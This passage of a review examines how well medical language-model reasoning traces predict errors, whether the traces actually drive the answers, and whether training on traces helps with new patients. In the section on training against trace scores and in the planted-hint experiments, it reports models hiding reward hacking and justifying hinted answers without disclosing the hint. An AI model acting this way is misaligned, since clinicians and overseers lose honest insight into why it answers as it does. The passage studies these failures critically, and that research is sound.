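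Xiong and colleagues used the score mainly for training. They trained each of three open models on 200 questions from a dataset and tested it on 500 others. The datasets were MedQA, MathQA (mathematical word problems) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). One version of each model learned from a reward for correct answers only, and another from a reward that also included $Q$ and the model's confidence. The table gives the MedQA results, with $Q$ graded by Llama 3.1 70B on a scale from 0 to 100.

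| Model | Reward in training | Accuracy | Rubric score $Q$ | AUROC of surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | None | 65.0% | 94.9 | 0.588 |
| | Correctness | 66.8% | 95.7 | 0.613 |
| | CoRA | 64.6% | 95.0 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 46.6% | 73.4 | 0.552 |
| | Correctness | 54.4% | 74.8 | 0.539 |
| | CoRA | 52.0% | 79.9 | 0.591 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 51.8% | 81.5 | 0.537 |
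| | Correctness | 54.6% | 82.6 | 0.503 |
| | CoRA | 55.6% | 94.5 | 0.554 |

The AUROCs in the last column come from a logistic regression that doesn't use the rubric. It predicts correctness from surface features of the trace, such as its length, number of steps, hedging words ("maybe", "likely"), signs of backtracking ("wait", "actually"), repetition and share of digits. Xiong and colleagues used cross-validation, so each prediction came from a regression fitted to other questions.

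Each model also had a fourth version, trained on worked examples. Across all versions, 11 of the 12 MedQA values lie between 0.50 and 0.60. With 500 questions, the uncertainty is about ±0.05, so several of these values could be due to chance, as could the differences between training methods. On MathQA the values ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. Xiong and colleagues suggest that mathematical traces contain more visible signs of whether the answer is correct, while medical answers depend more on knowledge that surface features don't reveal. A clinician would therefore learn very little about whether a medical answer is correct from the length of its trace or how often "maybe" appears in it.

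Xiong and colleagues report no AUROC for $Q$ itself, so their results leave open how well the rubric predicts errors. The averages do show that wrong answers often came with highly rated reasoning. Ministral 3 8B had an average $Q$ of 94.9 but was right only 65% of the time. Even if every right answer had a perfect 100, the wrong ones must have averaged at least

$$\frac{94.9 - 65.0}{0.35} \approx 85$$

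A fixed rule such as "trust any trace that scores above 80" would have accepted many wrong answers. The rubric could still rank answers well if right answers nearly always scored slightly higher than wrong ones, so the AUROC is needed to check this.

Xiong and colleagues instead emphasise the average gap between $Q$ and the model's confidence. CoRA reduced this gap for all three models on MedQA. For Ministral 3 8B, the gap was only about 6 points even before training, but the model's confidence was about 32 points higher than its accuracy, so $Q$ and the confidence were both much too high.

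### What a weak signal does in triage

A modest AUROC can seem less useful once someone works out how many cases a clinician would have to check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 150 wrong. A hospital flags low-scoring traces for review, which catches 60% of the wrong answers (sensitivity) and leaves 60% of the right answers unflagged (specificity).

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total | Error rate |
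|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 340 | 430 | 20.9% |
| Not flagged | 60 | 510 | 570 | 10.5% |
| All cases | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 15.0% |

Clinicians would find 90 errors by reviewing the 430 flagged cases, and 60 errors would remain in the unflagged cases. Reviewing 430 cases at random would find about 65 errors, so using the flag would catch about 25 more. If the scores are normally distributed, such a flag corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, slightly below the perplexity study's 0.67.

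Whether the flag is worth using depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to review a case. If a review always catches the error, and missing an error is as bad as doing $k$ reviews, then a group of cases is worth reviewing when its error rate is above $1/k$. The flagged cases are therefore worth reviewing when $k$ is above 4.8, and the others when $k$ is above 9.5. If $k$ is above 9.5, as it surely is for many diagnoses, the hospital should review all 1,000 cases, flagged or not.

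The Spanish exam has the opposite problem, because its penalty for errors is mild. A right answer earns three points and a wrong answer loses one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Even the least confident tenth of a model's answers on its other exams were right more often than that, so abstaining never helped, despite the AUROC of 0.80.

A signal that reached an AUROC of 0.80 in the hospital would do considerably better than the first flag. At a cut-off with 72% sensitivity and 72% specificity, it would flag 346 cases, including 108 errors, and miss 42 errors among the other 654. The cases that nobody reviews would still have an error rate of 6.4%.

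### Whether clinicians can use the trace themselves

A clinician can also read the model's written reasoning instead of relying on a score. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group had no help. Of the other three, one saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

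Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so some of the 7.2-point difference may come from more accurate diagnoses.

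The ability to detect wrong advice is a separate question. Spitzer and colleagues counted how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong:

| Format of GPT-4's output | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 80.0% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. It looked much safer than the list, but no better than the plain diagnosis. These figures rest on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. The radiologists don't seem to have treated flawed reasoning as a warning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning contained errors, they still agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8%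 when the reasoning was correct.

However, in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning than with the plain diagnosis (p = 0.016). The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found a similar split among people who could not check the answers themselves. They showed high school graduates hard science problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid a bonus for judging the answers correctly. Seeing the reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 76.0%. The reported accuracies imply that participants rejected slightly under half of the wrong answers with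 or without the trace. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer raised the share of wrong answers rejected to about 53%, though with 25 people in each group this could be chance.

Citations had a stronger effect in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. Physicians who saw apparent support for the model's answer were much worse at resisting wrong advice, but much better at accepting correct advice after starting out wrong. They accepted such correct advice 77% of the time with apparent support and 34% without it. Reporting only overall accuracy can hide this trade-off, because the benefit outweighs the harm when the model is usually right.

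### When models train on the score

A score that predicts errors today may stop doing so once developers train models to raise it. The CoRA reward shows how this could happen. For an answer with correctness $A$ (1 or 0), confidence $C$ and rubric score $Q$, the reward is

$$R = A(1 + 0.2\,T) - 0.2\,(1-A)\,C - 0.1\max(C-Q,\,0)$$

where $T$ is higher when $Q$ and $C$ are both high and close together. With a confidence of 0.95, the reward works out as follows:

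| | $Q$ = 0.5 | $Q$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.037 | 1.173 |
| Wrong answer | −0.235 | −0.195 |

The reward rightly gives far more weight to a correct answer than to a good trace. But a better-looking trace earns a higher reward even when the answer is wrong, because the last term penalises confidence that exceeds $Q$.

Even a difference of 0.04 can have a large effect in training, because GRPO normally scales rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. Suppose that all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong and equally confident, and that four have a $Q$ of 0.5 and four a $Q$ of 0.9. The attempts with the higher $Q$ get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as four right and four wrong answers with equal $Q$ would get. On questions the model can't solve, training can therefore push it towards more convincing arguments for wrong answers as strongly as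 it would push it towards right answers on questions it sometimes solves.

The results for Gemma 2 9B are consistent with this. With CoRA training, its average $Q$ on MedQA rose by 13 points while its accuracy rose by 3.8. By the same calculation as for Ministral, the minimum possible average $Q$ for its wrong answers rose from 62 to 88. Two other judge models also gave the trained version higher scores, so it learned more than one judge's quirks, but all three judges used the same rubric. The traces may have become better arguments, but a clinician who had learned to distrust traces scoring below 80 would still catch fewer errors with that rule than before.

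Training on a score does not always make traces less informative. On MathQA, the AUROC of Qwen2.5 7B's surface features rose from 0.665 to 0.741 with CoRA, although those features were not part of the reward. A direct test would compare $Q$'s AUROC on the same 500 questions before and after training.

Training can also remove warning signs from a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run where training put direct pressure on this reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (gaming the reward instead of doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

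A hospital that relies on a trace score should therefore ask the developer whether training rewarded that score or anything similar. After every model update, it should also repeat the test on recent cases with known outcomes and reset the cut-off if necessary.

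## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer

In the lung cancer trace from *OncoReason*, the model counted a lack of radiation therapy against a patient who had received it. To find out whether that mistake affected the prediction, researchers would have to correct the step, let the model continue from the corrected text, and see whether it still predicted death. Several teams have run related experiments on medical questions. Their results suggest that the written reasoning may not drive the answer, but some of these tests would give much the same results for a model whose reasoning was faithful.

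### What researchers change

| Intervention | What the model receives | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a cited concept | The question without a finding that the model cited | The answers before and after |
| Corrupt a step | The question, and the model's trace with a step deleted or altered | The answers before and after |
| Truncate the trace | The question, and only the first part of the trace | The answer from the full trace and the answer from the shortened one |
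| Change a clinical fact | The question with, say, "acute" changed to "chronic" | The answers, and whether the new trace mentions the change |
| Plant a hint | The question and a line naming one option as correct | The answers, and whether the trace mentions the hint |

Corrupting or truncating the model's reasoning trace while keeping the question fixed directly tests whether the text influences the answer. The other interventions change the question, and the model then writes a new trace. If the answer changes, the model was using the information that was altered, but it may have done so without relying on the trace.

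Barez and colleagues suggest a simple check for a single step: if the model gives the same answer when someone replaces the step with its logical negation, the step was irrelevant. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turn this idea into a probability. Suppose a trace led to the right answer $y$. The researcher replaces step $s_t$ with a corrupted version $\bar{s}_t$ and lets the model write new later steps $s'_{>t}$. The necessity of the step is

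$$\text{necessity}(s_t) = P\big(A_{\text{do}(s_{<t},\ \bar{s}_t,\ s'_{>t})} \neq y \ \big|\ A = y\big)$$

where "do" means that the researcher imposes the text. Sufficiency is the probability that imposing the whole trace would turn a wrong answer into a right one. A trace can be sufficient even if none of its steps is necessary. When Yu and colleagues dropped the unnecessary steps from traces for grade-school mathematics, the average trace shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.3 without any loss of accuracy.

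### Removing the findings a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps, and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. They describe this as removing a reasoning step, but they redacted the question rather than the trace. Their main measure is causal density, the average share of steps whose redaction changes the answer. For $N$ questions with $T_i$ steps each,

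$$\text{causal density} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(-t)} \neq \hat{y}_i\big]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the original answer and $\hat{y}_i^{(-t)}$ the answer after redacting the quotation from step $t$. They also report the damage rate, the share of redactions that make a right answer wrong, and the rescue rate, the share that make a wrong answer right.

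| Model | Original accuracy | Causal density | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Only about one step in ten was individually causal by this measure. The last two columns have different denominators, so they don't support Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that redactions improved answers more often than they harmed them. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones before redaction, so the average redaction turned about 4.6 right answers wrong (5% of 92) and about 2.5 wrong answers right (31% of 8). Accuracy after redaction fell to 90% for ChatGPT-5, 78% for Claude and 84% for Gemini, so the models' answers did depend on some of the text they had quoted.

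Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept's explicit mention from the question and asked again. If $C$ is the set of cited concepts and $q \setminus c$ the question without concept $c$, then

$$\text{causal score} = \frac{\big|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}\big|}{|C|}$$

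About 23% of the cited concepts were causal in this sense. Surprisingly, the average score was lower for right answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them in plausible clinical language. If so, the most accurate answers would tend to come with the least faithful written reasoning. But both the low scores and the gap between right and wrong answers have more ordinary explanations.

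### When several findings each suffice

One question that Afolabi and colleagues used describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and large microbe-filled vacuoles in his white blood cells. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The model quoted different findings in each of its three steps: the infections, the skin and hair, and the vacuoles.

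The first redaction removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still reports that the boy has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information. Even removing every mention of the infections might not have changed a good answer, because the silver hair and the vacuoles together point strongly to this syndrome. A doctor who used all three findings could lose any one of them and still make the same diagnosis, so that doctor's honest explanation would score zero on causal density.

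A model might follow one simple rule, "diagnose the syndrome if the patient has silver hair or the vacuoles". Both findings drive its answers, but when a patient has both, removing either one changes nothing. Only removing the two together exposes the dependence. Five cited findings make ten pairs and 31 possible combinations, so the number of tests grows quickly. If a researcher removes too many findings, the question no longer has an answer. Because redundant findings can hide dependence, Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figures are a lower bound, and Bolla and colleagues also list redundant clues as a limitation.

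Redundant clues could also help explain why right answers had lower causal scores. Easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so models get them right and removing one clue rarely matters. Bolla and colleagues found that causal scores rose with difficulty, which they measured by how many of the six models answered each question correctly. For MiniMax-M2.5, the average score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

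*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such tests can work poorly outside mathematics. Two annotators with expertise in language model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful, and the team checked which automated methods agreed with the labels. On biology questions, removing steps identified unfaithful traces worse than random guessing for three of the four models. Shen and colleagues conclude that interventions are unreliable when reasoning is redundant or loosely connected. The labels are also imperfect, because the annotators could see only the text and not what produced the answer.

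By those labels, 52% of traces with wrong answers were unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Bolla and colleagues found the opposite. The annotators may have been harsher on reasoning that led to a wrong answer, but the conflict is a good reason to treat neither result as settled.

### Answers that change on their own

Language models usually run with some randomness, so they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model repeats its right answers in 95% of fresh runs and its wrong ones in 60%. If a researcher removes concepts that have no influence, the causal score will still be 0.05 for right answers and 0.40 for wrong ones. The test therefore needs to report how often the answer changes with nothing removed.

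Bolla and colleagues do not report that rate, but their other results give a rough idea of it. They asked each question ten times and measured answer consistency, the share of runs that gave the same answer. If answer $j$ appears with probability $p_j$, two independent runs disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2 \ \geq\ 1 - \max_j p_j$$

so the average rate of disagreement is at least one minus the answer consistency. They also had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question three times without changing its clinical content, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The table sets both figures beside the causal scores.

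| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase | Minimum expected change between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% | 27% |

Averaged over the six models, removing a concept changed 25% of answers, and identical runs should give different answers at least 12% of the time. If the removal test was as random as the repeated runs, noise could account for about half of the apparent causal effect, and for nearly all of it in OpenBioLLM-8B. Noise would also produce the negative correlation of −0.47 that Bolla and colleagues found between answer consistency and causal score, because a model that rarely changes its answer between identical runs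 will also rarely change it after a removal. They interpret the correlation as a sign that consistent models rely on stable shortcuts.

In three of the six models, rewording alone seems to change as many answers as removing a cited concept. In the other three, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removal changed answers more often than rewording, by 9 to 19 percentage points, so some of the cited concepts probably affected the answers. This comparison is rough because a paraphrase rewrites the whole question and may also lose clinical details.

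In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and cited five concepts. Three counted as causal, including "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Both are conclusions the model drew, not findings in the printed case, so there was nothing about them to remove, yet the answer changed after each attempted removal. It also changed after one of the three paraphrases.

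A better test compares each removal with a placebo, an edit of similar size that should not matter:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{finding removed}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{placebo edit})$$

Results from Xu and colleagues allow this comparison for nine open models, although they tested random sentences instead of cited ones. They ran the models without randomness, so identical questions should get identical answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's coffee drinking, still changed between 17% and 72% of answers. In eight of the models, the share of answers that changed was 14 to 18 percentage points higher when a sentence was deleted from the question than when an irrelevant one was added. In the ninth, it was no higher. Most of these models therefore use the facts in a question, but nearly any edit can change an answer the model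 is uncertain about.

### Changing clinical facts

Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and generated about 364,000 altered outputs. Some edits changed the question by making an old patient a child or the reverse, swapping the patient's sex, negating a finding ("reports" became "does not report") or reversing a severity term, as in the question about mountain sickness. A program then checked whether the new trace mentioned the new fact and whether the answer had changed. These results cover 10,615 edits and the 11 models whose traces the researchers had stored.

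| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate:

$$\text{CDR} = P(\text{trace does not mention the edit and answer does not change})$$

The paper presents how often the traces fail to mention the edit as its main evidence that the written reasoning doesn't drive the answer. The program checked for mentions by simple word matching, but a judge model that looked for the meaning of the edit found a similar rate, 74.3%. The rate varies between models, from 26% for Meditron-7B to 96% for BioMistral-7B, whose very short traces leave little room to mention anything.

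But in most of these cases the answer should not have changed. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and never agreed that the correct answer had clearly changed. For 98.5%, both judged it to be either unchanged or ambiguous. Some of the edits they reviewed only added an irrelevant sentence, but the result still means that an unchanged answer is usually no evidence against a model. The remaining objection is that the trace did not mention the new fact, which is only sometimes a fault. More than half of the edits probably changed age or sex, which may have no bearing on the question. The mountain sickness trace, which kept to the acute form, is a clearer failure.

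The right-hand column of the table is more troubling for anyone who relies on traces. When an edit changed the answer, the trace mentioned the new fact only 15% of the time (2.9 out of 19.5). Some of these changes may reflect the general sensitivity to wording that irrelevant sentences exposed, but a clinician reading the trace would still usually not learn what had changed the answer. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that ten were harmful. In one example, changing a patient's demographic details led the model to treat a sepsis-like case as non-urgent.

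### Changing the trace itself

Xu and colleagues also edited the traces. They cut them short, deleted or swapped steps, altered numbers or inserted a neutral sentence, then removed the stated final answer and let the model continue. Across the 14 models the median change in accuracy was about zero, and in 11 of them accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. This experiment comes closest to testing whether the text drives the answer, but it has three weaknesses.

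- *The question stayed visible.* A model that notices a gap in the trace can work out the answer again.
- *The corruptions were mild.* The altered numbers moved by between 1 and 7, and one of the neutral sentences was a reminder about the order of operations. None of the edits planted a false medical claim, such as "the tumour shrank" where it had grown.
- *Accuracy hides changes that cancel out.* If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, accuracy stays the same although the trace affected 20 answers.

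Deleting a step from Mistral-7B's trace changed 22% of its answers and truncating the trace changed 30%, but average accuracy rose slightly after these edits. Inserting a neutral sentence, as a control, changed 15%. In the seven models with traces long enough to truncate, truncation changed 8 to 18 percentage points more answers than the neutral sentence did. The trace therefore seems to influence some answers in those models, but not in a way that makes them more accurate overall.

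A comparison with direct answering also suggests that the written reasoning affects the answer. Writing it made little difference to the median model's accuracy, but lowered accuracy by 12.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The different prompt or answer format may explain some of the loss.

Xu and colleagues also report an early-commitment rate, the share of questions on which the model keeps its answer after at least one truncation. The rate is around 0.9 for several models, which suggests that they settle on an answer early. But a model counts as committed even if it keeps its answer only when given the first 75% of the trace, which may already include the diagnosis.

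### Planted hints

Hints avoid much of this ambiguity because researchers know what they added. Afolabi and colleagues ended each question with a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models had to explain their reasoning in two to four sentences.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
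| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Between 72% and 82% of the answers changed, far more than run-to-run noise could plausibly explain. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini wrote medical justifications for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but followed it equally often either way. A program counted the mentions by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtler ones.

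Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A short explanation may leave out the planted answer but still describe medical considerations that played some part. Even so, these results are the clearest evidence here that a trace can omit the main cause of an answer. They don't show that the trace has no influence, since a model could follow the planted answer and also be influenced by its own written justification.

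### What a decorative trace can still predict

These experiments give good evidence that traces leave out important causes of the answers, and weaker evidence that traces have no effect on the answers. Most of the models Xu and colleagues tested were small, and all three studies used multiple-choice questions, so the results may differ for free-text clinical work. For newer models, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the Institute's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes frontier models solving increasingly hard problems without visible reasoning.

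Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasoning trace may help a reader judge whether an answer is right even if the trace doesn't drive the answer. But the correlation between the trace and the answer's accuracy then depends on whatever produces both the trace and the answer, and this may change from one group of patients to another.

Suppose a deliberately silly survival model predicts death whenever a patient's record is longer than two pages. Its hospital has 100 patients, 50 with long records and 50 with short ones. Of the patients with long records, 45 died, and of those with short records, 35 survived. Long records also contain more for the model to describe, so its reasoning traces for those patients are more detailed.

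| | Detailed traces | Right | Brief traces | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Hospital with longer records | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 | – |

At the original hospital, the amount of detail predicts accuracy with an AUROC of 0.66, although the reasoning does not affect the answers. The second hospital has the same mix of patients but keeps long records for everyone, so the model predicts death for all 100 patients and writes a detailed trace each time. A clinician who had learned to expect 90% accuracy from detailed traces would find only 60% there, and the level of detail would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

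The planted hints had a comparable effect in a real experiment. A single added line cut accuracy by 65 to 74 points. Nobody scored the traces, but a score that rewards plausible medical prose might have barely changed. Shen and colleagues also found that the share of traces labelled unfaithful rose from 20% on familiar kinds of biology questions to 74% on unfamiliar ones.

Even when the written reasoning drives the answer, the answer can be wrong at a new hospital because the model may reason from a premise that is false there. But a clinician could find the false premise in the text, and correcting it should change the answer.

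## Testing whether learning to reason helps on new patients

In *OncoReason*, training on reasoning traces as well as answers raised F1 by four points for one model and six for another, but all the test patients came from the hospital that supplied the training data. To show that learning to reason helps a model generalise, researchers need test patients who differ from the training patients. They also need a way to tell which features of the traces helped.

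### Five kinds of test

| Test | What changes | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the individual patients | Whether the model relies on habits of the one hospital |
| Later patients | Treatments, guidelines and record-keeping | Whether it relies on habits that have stayed the same |
| Other hospitals | The population and the way clinicians write | Whether it can do other tasks |
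| Other tasks | The question the model must answer | Whether it works for patients elsewhere |
| Reworded cases | Only the wording | Whether it can handle patients who really differ |

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for several kinds of unfamiliar test data. *Med-U1* (2025), for example, tests a model on eight unfamiliar medical tasks, including college medicine and medical genetics. Good results on those tasks are only weak evidence that a model will do well on patients at another hospital. *EHR-R1* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on records from a Boston hospital and tests them on new records from that hospital, on records from the same hospital prepared for a different diagnostic task, and on records from Stanford, where the population and recording practices differ.

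A comparison of the models should use their accuracy on the new patients, not the drop from the old ones. For example, if an answers-only model falls from 80% to 70% accuracy at a new hospital and a trace-trained model falls from 76% to 69%, the trace-trained model has the smaller drop but is less accurate at both hospitals.

### Information from the future

Old records often contain information that nobody had at the time of the prediction. Suppose a model has to predict, on the evening after an operation, whether the patient will go home the next day. A discharge summary written the next afternoon reveals the answer. If the summary stays in the test data, the model will look more accurate than it would be for new patients, whose summaries don't exist yet.

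Removing later entries is hard because many have no exact time. The Boston data gave no times for diagnosis codes, so Liao and colleagues treated a hospital stay's diagnoses as recorded one minute before discharge. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) left a wider margin in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*. They wanted to predict dementia up to five years ahead, and deleted everything recorded in the year before the diagnosis.

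Even notes with correct dates may reveal the outcome. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 spine operations at one American medical centre. In 438 cases, the patient went home the next day. Notes from the day of surgery often included phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". Cho and colleagues trained a small clinical language model on the notes and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. "Discharge" and "dc" were among the most influential words. They then masked such words in the training notes and trained the model again, leaving the test notes unchanged.

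| | Original model | Discharge words masked in training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for next-day discharge | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted discharges that were real | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The AUROC here measures how well the model separates patients who went home the next day from those who stayed, not right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Some of the original model's accuracy seems to have come from the staff's own announcements. Cho and colleagues did not mask random words as a control, so it is hard to say how much. They also acknowledge that some of this language is legitimate clinical planning. A surgeon's expectation is available that evening and is probably a good predictor, but the surgeon learns nothing new from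 a model that repeats it.

The choice of notes may also have leaked the outcome. For patients who went home the day after surgery, Cho and colleagues kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they describe removing only the notes written from the day before discharge onwards. Taken literally, this would keep notes from the third day for a patient who stayed a week, and any mention of the third day would show that the patient had not gone home the day after surgery. Elsewhere they describe the input as notes from the day of surgery only, so this may only be a problem of wording. Using the same cut-off time for every patient would rule out this leak.

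A simple calculation shows why a model that relies on such phrases could fail elsewhere. Suppose that "home tomorrow" appears in the notes of 80% of patients who leave the next day and 5% of the others. A model that uses only this phrase has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + 0.80 - 0.05}{2} \approx 0.88$$

At a hospital where staff rarely write down their plans, the phrase might appear for 10% and 5% of patients in the two groups, and the AUROC would be 0.53. Cho and colleagues did not test their models at a second hospital, so we don't know whether masking would have helped there.

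Written reasoning does not prevent this. "The team expects to discharge her tomorrow" is clear, relevant and supported by the record, so a judge would probably give it a high score. As with the model that relied on long records, the trace score could then predict accuracy at the original hospital but not at another.

### The decisive experiment

With future information removed, a researcher can test the value of traces by training four versions of the same model on the same patients:

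- *Answers only.* The model learns to go straight from the record to the answer.
- *Correct traces.* The model learns to write sound reasoning about the patient and then answer.
- *Shuffled traces.* Each record comes with a trace about a different patient who had the same outcome. The style and the conclusion stay the same, but the reasoning doesn't fit the record.
- *Filler.* The model learns to write irrelevant text of the same length as a trace before it answers.

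Shuffling only among patients with the same outcome matters, because otherwise many traces would argue for the opposite of the answer that follows. A researcher can also use wrong traces, which cite false facts about the right patient. All versions need the same amount of tuning and several random seeds, and they should face the same external patients. If $A$, $C$, $S$ and $F$ are the external accuracies of the four versions, the total benefit of correct traces splits into three parts:

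$$C - A = (F - A) + (S - F) + (C - S)$$

$F - A$ is the effect of writing something before answering, which gives the model more computation. $S - F$ is the effect of medical prose that doesn't fit the patient, and $C - S$ is the effect of reasoning that fits the patient. Shuffled traces could do harm, which would inflate $C - S$, so it should be read alongside $C - A$.

| Result on external patients | Most likely meaning |
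|---|---|
| Correct traces beat the other three | Sound reasoning about the patient helps. |
| Correct and shuffled traces tie, and beat the rest | The model gains from medical text or its format, not from reasoning about the patient. |
| Correct traces, shuffled traces and filler tie, and beat answers only | The extra computation helps. |
| Answers only and filler tie, and beat both kinds of trace | Writing medical prose before answering does harm. |
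| All four tie | Traces make no difference to accuracy. |
| Correct traces win at the training hospital only | The traces taught something specific to that hospital. |

A tie on a small test is weak evidence that two versions are equally accurate. If only one of the two is right for 10% of patients, detecting a difference of two percentage points in accuracy four times out of five would take about 2,000 external patients.

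### Right, wrong and empty traces

None of the experiments described here both compared all four versions and tested on patients from another hospital. The closest tests of wrong, shuffled and empty traces come from outside medicine.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks, with and without reasoning traces written by GPT-3.5. The traces raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematical problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. When they replaced the traces with an equal number of blank tokens, accuracy on those tasks was about the same as with answers only. So the harm came from the content of the traces, not from the format or the delay before the answer.

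*Beyond Semantics* (2025) tests shuffled traces on mazes, using the steps of a search algorithm as the reasoning. Giving a small share of the training mazes another maze's trace lowered accuracy. With larger shares, accuracy recovered and eventually matched or exceeded that of normal training, even though the traces the model wrote became less and less valid. The paper suggests that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness. In the experiment above, this result would correspond to a $C - S$ of about zero or below.

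Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared correct and incorrect traces for question answering. In one dataset, CoTemp QA, a model reads a list of dated facts and works out, for instance, which other employer someone had while working at a university. The correct trace names the relation between the dates and quotes the fact that answers the question. The incorrect trace gets both wrong, but the right answer still follows it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

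| Dataset | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
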